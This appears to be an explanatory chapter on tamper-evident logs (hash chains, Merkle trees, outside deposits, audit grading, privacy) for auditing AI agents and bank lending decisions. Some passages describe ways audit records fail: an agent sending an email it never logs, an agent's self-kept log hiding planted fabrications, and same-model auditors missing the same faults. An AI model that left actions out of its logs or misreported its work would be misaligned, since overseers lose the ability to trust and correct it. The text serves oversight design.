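Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256 for H, whose fingerprints are 32 bytes long. To make the steps easier to follow, we can use a toy function that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new content, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose a log holds the number of seconds an analyst spent on each of five files, and the chain starts from 0.

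1. The first review took 40 seconds. 7 × 0 + 40 = 40, so the fingerprint is 40.
2. The second took 65 seconds. 7 × 40 + 65 = 345, so the fingerprint is 45.
3. The third took 4 seconds. 7 × 45 + 4 = 319, so the fingerprint is 19.
4. The fourth took 58 seconds. 7 × 19 + 58 = 191, so the fingerprint is 91.
5. The fifth took 72 seconds. 7 × 91 + 72 = 709, so the fingerprint is 09.

A manager who is embarrassed by the four-second review now changes it to 64 seconds.

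| Entry | Seconds after the change | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint a checker calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 65 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 64 | 19 | 79 |
| 4 | 58 | 91 | 11 |
| 5 | 72 | 09 | 49 |

The checker finds the first mismatch at entry 3. If the manager replaces the stored 19 with 79, entry 4 no longer matches, because 7 × 79 + 58 gives 11 but the log has 91. To hide the change, the manager has to recalculate every fingerprint from entry 3 to the end.

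The toy function is too weak for real use. Changing the 4 seconds to 104 would produce 19 again, so nobody would notice. With SHA-256, no one knows a practical way to find two different contents with the same fingerprint.

### What the chain misses

Someone can delete the end of a log without breaking the chain. If the manager removes entries 4 and 5, the remaining three still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for AI assistants that view a user's screen, reports that its chain check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one.

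The owner can also rebuild the whole chain. *AuditWeave* (2026), a proposed evidence system for AI-assisted work, acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage could alter an entry and recalculate everything after it. It suggests regularly publishing the latest fingerprint through an independent timestamping service.

Suppose the bank deposits the fingerprint 09 and the number of entries, five, with such a service at midnight. A log with three entries, or one that ends in 49, would not match the deposit. The manager can still rewrite anything added since the last deposit, so hourly deposits leave fewer entries open to change than daily ones.

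The outsider also has to keep the deposited fingerprint secure. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes software for testing AI under a regulator's supervision, with tamper-evident logging running for two components. The paper notes that the reliability of this logging also depends on synchronised clocks and on who keeps the published fingerprint. A bank that held the only copy of the fingerprint could replace it along with the log.

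Deposits do nothing about events that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The system protects events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event will reach it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent's log lists three emails with attachments, and all its signatures and fingerprints are valid. But the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four such emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or an employee may have used the same account, and it would take another record to determine which.

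Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that records written by the agent and the team that runs it can never establish the claim on their own. If the agent sent an unapproved email and didn't log it, the log would be identical to one from a month in which it sent no such email. Support has to come from records that neither the agent nor the team controls, such as the gateway's. Disproving the claim takes only one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

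A test by Dai and colleagues, cited by Zhao, provides some support for this. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28.

The bank could therefore use the firm that prints its letters as a second source. If the bank's log shows 940 refusals in a month and the firm posted 960 refusal letters, an auditor knows to look for 20 missing entries.

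### Proving one entry among a million

The refused applicant may want proof that the entry the bank showed her is in the log. With a chain, she would need every later entry to recompute the deposited fingerprint, and those entries concern other people.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. If four entries have the fingerprints A, B, C and D, the software combines A and B into E, and C and D into F. It then combines E and F into a single fingerprint, the root, which changes if any entry changes. The bank deposits the root with an outsider.

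If the applicant's entry is the third, she calculates its fingerprint, C, herself. The bank gives her two other fingerprints, D and E, without showing her anyone else's data. She combines C with D to get F, combines E with F to get the root, and compares her result with the deposited root.

Every time the log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and the proof gains one fingerprint. Proving one entry in a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore takes 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

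Zhang (2026) built a log of this kind in *Right to History*, for agents that run on a person's own computer. A proof for one of 10,000 entries took 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes, because a tree with 13 levels holds only 8,192 entries. The median action took less than 1.3 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a bank that makes a few thousand lending decisions a day. But Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the tree, so the tree needs outside deposits, as a chain does.

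The owner must also show that the log has only grown since the last deposit. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree data structure for logs kept by an untrusted owner. Auditors challenge the owner to prove that particular entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions.

Similar logs already exist for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) proposes that browsers and other software eventually reject any certificate that isn't in a public log, which would force issuers to log them all. To keep unlogged refusals from reaching applicants, a bank could similarly have its printer post a refusal letter only after receiving proof that the decision is in the log.

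### Grading the auditor and the evidence

An intact log is of limited use if the auditor has a reason to overlook what is in it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose giving each audit of an AI agent three separate grades from 0 to 3. One is for who controls and pays the auditor. Another is for how little technology the auditor shares with the audited system, since two agents built on the same model may miss the same faults. The third is for how hard the evidence is to falsify:

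| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent or anyone who runs it |
| 1 | Logs kept by the provider | The provider, or an operator with access to them |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle tree whose root an outsider has witnessed | A provider that invents a record before adding it |
| 3 | Records from hardware that proves which software produced them | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |

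The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an audit could get a grade of 0 even though a regulator appointed the auditor, because the auditor used the same model as the audited agent and relied on the agent's own account.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using a second agent from the same model family and reading the provider's logs would find and report 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed in two of the four fault classes, and none in the other two. They chose the inputs themselves, and other plausible values give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%. The zero stays the same across those values, but it depends on their assumption that only tamper-evident records would reveal the other two kinds of fault. They measured no deployed agent and warn against quoting the results as expected detection rates.

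Their own calculations also count against relying on the overall grade. An internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 finds and reports 51.6% of faults in its worst class, while an outside firm with 2 on every scale finds and reports 45.8%, despite its higher overall grade. This is a good reason to publish all three grades, as the protocol requires.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite measurements of a problem that no grade captures. A verification company that kept fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses had to exclude 82 because its tool might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped exactly at its size limit. A fingerprint of a partly read page is still valid for the part that was read, so they want each important record to show whether the capture finished and what it left out.

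### Whether the record answers the question

Even a complete, unaltered log may not contain what a court needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for yes-or-no questions about particular events. The record must identify which events belong to the relevant legal category and show the relation between them that the answer depends on.

One of Janssen's questions is whether a human was able to intervene. An ordinary log shows that the bank's software issued a refusal at 10:02:05 and had permission to do so. To answer the question, the log would also have to show whether an analyst with authority to stop the refusal received the case in time. For example, an analyst who received it at 10:02:03 would have had two seconds to intervene.

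In another of the paper's examples, one agent at a company is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned deal, and a second is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The log shows two permitted actions. Whether the company broke the law depends on whether the message contained information from the documents, which a list of actions and times cannot show.

Janssen argues all this from examples and has not yet tested it. The planned experiment would give three panels of experts the same cases with different records: a plain log, a log that also traces where information came from, and a log that adds the legal categories to that. If the first panel did as well as the third on the questions about relations, the criterion would be wrong or trivial.

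The core of the argument is hard to dispute, since nobody can read a fact from a record that doesn't contain it. The experiment matters because experienced investigators might work out the answer from other clues. Janssen accepts that a record could meet the criterion and still be false. For example, the bank could record an analyst as available when she was on holiday.

### Linking the record to the result

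Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, start from a practical difficulty: a company may keep every log of its programming agents and still be unable to tell which sessions produced a particular piece of code. Their design connects the two:

1. Software outside the agent's control records each session, including the instructions, the tools used and the results.
2. When someone saves a finished change to the code, the software signs a statement that identifies the change and lists the fingerprint of every session log behind it.
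3. A registry stores the statement and the logs.
4. Before the change goes live, a checkpoint verifies the signature and the fingerprints and applies the company's rules. If the statement is missing, the change stops there.

Blocking changes that have no statement gives staff a reason to keep records, much as rejecting unlogged certificates gives issuers a reason to log them. But it doesn't ensure that the records are complete. If four sessions shaped the code and the software captured three, the statement will list three and the change will still pass the checkpoint. Kainan and Hershman accept that a valid signature doesn't show that a statement is complete or true.

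Each statement must name an accountable owner and, in work where a person stays involved, a reviewer. In the paper's example, the same developer fills both roles. A checkpoint that only checks that the reviewer field is filled in would let her approve her own work. To enforce the four-eyes principle, a company would have to require the two names to differ.

The paper specifies the format and describes the components, but it reports no results from using them, and its sample records are invented. Both authors work at the software company JFrog, and the samples store their logs in a JFrog registry, so the company could benefit if others adopt the design.

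### Who may read, keep and delete the log

The mortgage applicant's entry includes her income and perhaps mentions her new baby. It also shows when a named analyst opened the file and how long the analyst spent on it. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that better evidence generally means keeping more records for longer. They suggest applying tamper-evidence only to the records an auditor's conclusions will rest on.

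Access rules can limit the harm. The table gives one possible arrangement for the bank.

| Person | May read | May change or delete |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Entries about her own case | Nothing, but may ask for a correction |
| Analyst | Entries for cases assigned to her | Nothing, but may add a correction |
| Team manager | Totals for the team | Nothing |
| Auditor | Entries needed for a stated investigation | Nothing |
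| Database administrator | Encrypted entries only | Nothing without a second person's approval |
| Records officer | Dates and case numbers | Personal data whose retention period has ended |

Removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain. The bank can still delete personal data if it keeps that data in a separate store and builds the chain from fingerprints of it. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the data and leaves the chain intact. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents with signed permissions, uses fingerprints in place of sensitive values for this reason.

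A plain fingerprint of a salary isn't safe, because someone could fingerprint every likely salary until one matched. The bank should add a long random number to the salary before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the data. After deletion, an auditor can still confirm that an entry existed but can no longer check whether the refusal was fair. The bank should therefore keep the data at least until the applicant's deadline to complain has passed.

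Copies need the same rules. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, a paper on AI assistants built into phones and computers, Chung and Badhe (2026) warn that summaries and inferred facts can be as sensitive as the original data, and that deletion has to reach backups too. If an AI tool reads the bank's log and notes that an applicant is probably pregnant, deleting her application form won't remove the note.

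A second, independent log creates another copy of the data, so Zhao would limit that log to the fields needed to check a particular claim. The printer in the earlier example needs a case number, a date and the type of letter, but not the applicant's income.

The analyst also has an interest in privacy. A log detailed enough to show that she read a file also shows when she took a break and how her speed compares with her colleagues'. An employer can readily turn review times into a measure of productivity, as Cigna did with its scorecards. If the analyst knows that her manager tracks her review times, she may spend less time on a difficult file, which would make the oversight worse.

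The bank could withhold individual timings from line managers and release them only for an investigation or an announced test, as suggested in the table. It should also tell analysts what it records. But a manager who sees only team totals may not notice that one analyst approves everything in four seconds. An auditor could look for such patterns and pass on the analyst's name only after examining some of the files.

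### A click is not a thought

A log can show that someone clicked to approve a decision without showing that they thought about it. Zhao lists what the approver understood among the things that even a complete set of records cannot prove.

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an approval step may record a reviewer's click that could not have changed the action. The book advises checking whether a rejection blocks every route to the action and whether a changed action needs a new approval. Its author ran this check on an approval queue meant to reserve certain decisions for people, and the queue failed.

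An auditor would learn more from a record of what the analyst thought before she saw the score. If she first wrote "approve, income will recover" and refused the loan a minute after seeing a yellow light, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the score changed her mind. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends the same kind of record for reviewers of AI-written software.

If the reviewer wrote "refuse" both times, the auditor would know that she hadn't copied the score but not whether she had thought about the application.
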